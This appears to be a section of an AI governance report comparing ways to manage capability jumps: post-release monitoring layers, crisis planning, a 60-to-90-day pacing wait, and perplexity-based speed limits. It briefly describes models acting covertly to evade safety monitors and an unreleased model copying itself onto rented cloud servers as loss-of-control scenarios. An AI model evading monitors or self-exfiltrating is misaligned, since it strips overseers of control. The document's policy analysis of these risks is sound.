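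Restricting access has drawbacks even when the model is dangerous. AISI notes that open weights let people keep their data private, adapt a model and do safety research that they can't do through a company's website. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to relying on a single chokepoint also applies, because one theft or one careless rival would end the head start. The developer also has to decide when to widen access, which requires knowing how capable other models have become.

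### Monitoring and withdrawal after release

Monitoring is more useful when users find abilities that testers missed. Anthropic's 2024 plans describe four layers. The company checks who gets looser safeguards. Classifiers, models trained to sort text, screen questions and answers as they appear. Afterwards, an inexpensive model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model. When someone discovers a new way around the safeguards, a response team fixes the weakness and retrains the classifiers.

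An invented example shows why scanning has two stages. Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations a day, ten of which are serious attempts to make a weapon. The cheap model flags one conversation in 1,000, which leaves 100,000 for the stronger model to check. The stronger model passes on one in 100 of those, which leaves 1,000 for people to read. If each stage catches 90 per cent of the real attempts that reach it, those 1,000 conversations will include about eight of the ten.

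Monitoring after release is well suited to catching capabilities that emerge through better elicitation, because the developer can see new prompts and tools as people start to use them. However, a classifier trained on known dangers may miss an unfamiliar one, and a warning may come too late to prevent an attack. Monitoring can also cover a model before release. Anthropic's August report describes automated checks on internal use, training and evaluations, as well as classifiers that block some actions. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, so to trust its monitors, it has to measure how well the models can evade them.

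Once monitoring finds a danger, a company that has kept the weights private can tighten safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model, though customers who depend on it will object.

### Preparing for a crisis without a forecast

Governments can prepare for failures whose timing nobody can predict. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual method of ranking risks by likelihood and impact. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate a disease spread by people without symptoms, as COVID-19 was. The country's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which would exclude many dangers from advanced AI.

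The researchers suggest starting from what a government must be able to do. For example, an unreleased model might copy itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can ask now who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and whether that agency could legally order a shutdown, without estimating how likely the event is. To cover a wide range of events, the researchers choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, and write a scenario for each of the eight combinations. They do this for hacking, biology, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. They then rate how much each government ability would help in each scenario.

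In a pilot, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. The exception, a rule that counted only abilities that would stop the crisis, favoured containing a model already in use. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities had no substitute. If each of those 12 had an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready, the chance that all were ready would be 28 per cent.

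Mengesha and colleagues do not put much weight on these rankings. They rated only 13 of 65 abilities, at most twice each, and did the rating themselves. The method could still prepare a government for a jump that no company foresaw. It cannot help if the first failure is irreversible, and officials still need to detect the crisis in time. Someone also has to keep measuring the agreed warning signs that show when to revise the plan.

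### A wait of 60 to 90 days

The remaining proposals would slow development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply before release, when the public may not know the model exists. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says Anthropic's newly published data include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model is clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

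The wait would not make a jump any smaller, but it would give people time to discover the jump before it contributed to another. Sixty days is longer than the six weeks in which Anthropic's staff discovered Mythos Preview's worst behaviour, and more than twice as long as OpenAI needed to strengthen Astra's safeguards. But it is short for a biological trial with people, and far too short to rebuild the security around model weights. If the wait covered only AI research, the model could also still cause harm in other internal work.

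Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company builds up unused abilities, known as an overhang, during a delay like this, and progress can be unusually fast when the delay ends. They still think the extra time can be worth it. A regulator also needs a measure of ability to decide which models are "much stronger".

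### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using a measure of pre-training for such limits. A model reads part of a text that it did not see in training and gives a probability to every possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

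According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and the company's models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

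Companies would agree on a series of limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. This would reduce the size of jumps from pre-training, including those caused by better algorithms, which a compute limit would miss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, the threshold in California's SB 53.

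Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave that figure as evidence that better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) partly supports this with an outside estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If training compute grows about fivefold a year, algorithms account for slightly more than half of the combined growth.

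#### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but described three weaknesses. The first is that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models using Anthropic's capability index, with scores given by 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report:

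| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 equals about a year and a half of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace, yet the loss barely changed. A limit on the loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it would have stopped o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI's loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set at GPT-4's level would therefore have permitted most of the progress from reasoning models. It would have had much more effect in 2026, because pre-training has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned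 that rules based on the scale of pre-training would weaken as companies turned to reasoning at run time.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Subtler tricks might change how the model divides text into tokens. If a new method produced 10 per cent fewer, longer tokens and the whole text remained equally hard to predict, a loss of 0.76 would rise to 0.84 with no change in ability. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors inspect the training methods and try to draw out hidden abilities, which raises the elicitation problem again.

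Third, a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the delay to find better training methods.

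One estimate suggests that a limit might still roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, finds that the general ability of open reasoning models with the same perplexity rises 52 per cent as fast as that of the best open models (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). If the same ratio held for the leading companies, and for hacking, an ability that doubles every 4.7 months would take about nine months to double under a limit. Ivanov is unsure that the ratio would hold, especially once companies could improve their models only through later training and computing at run time.

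Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite its flaws, but would prefer to limit algorithmic progress as well. Cotra also calls perplexity a natural measure to limit. Developers would still have to test for hacking or biological skills after each step, because they cannot infer those skills from perplexity. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Safety testers already struggle to measure each of these.

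The companies' published losses are not yet comparable either, because each company measures loss on its own private code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. It would have to stay secret, since a company that trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI names no outside verifier in its essays, while Kaplan suggests having evaluators work inside the companies.
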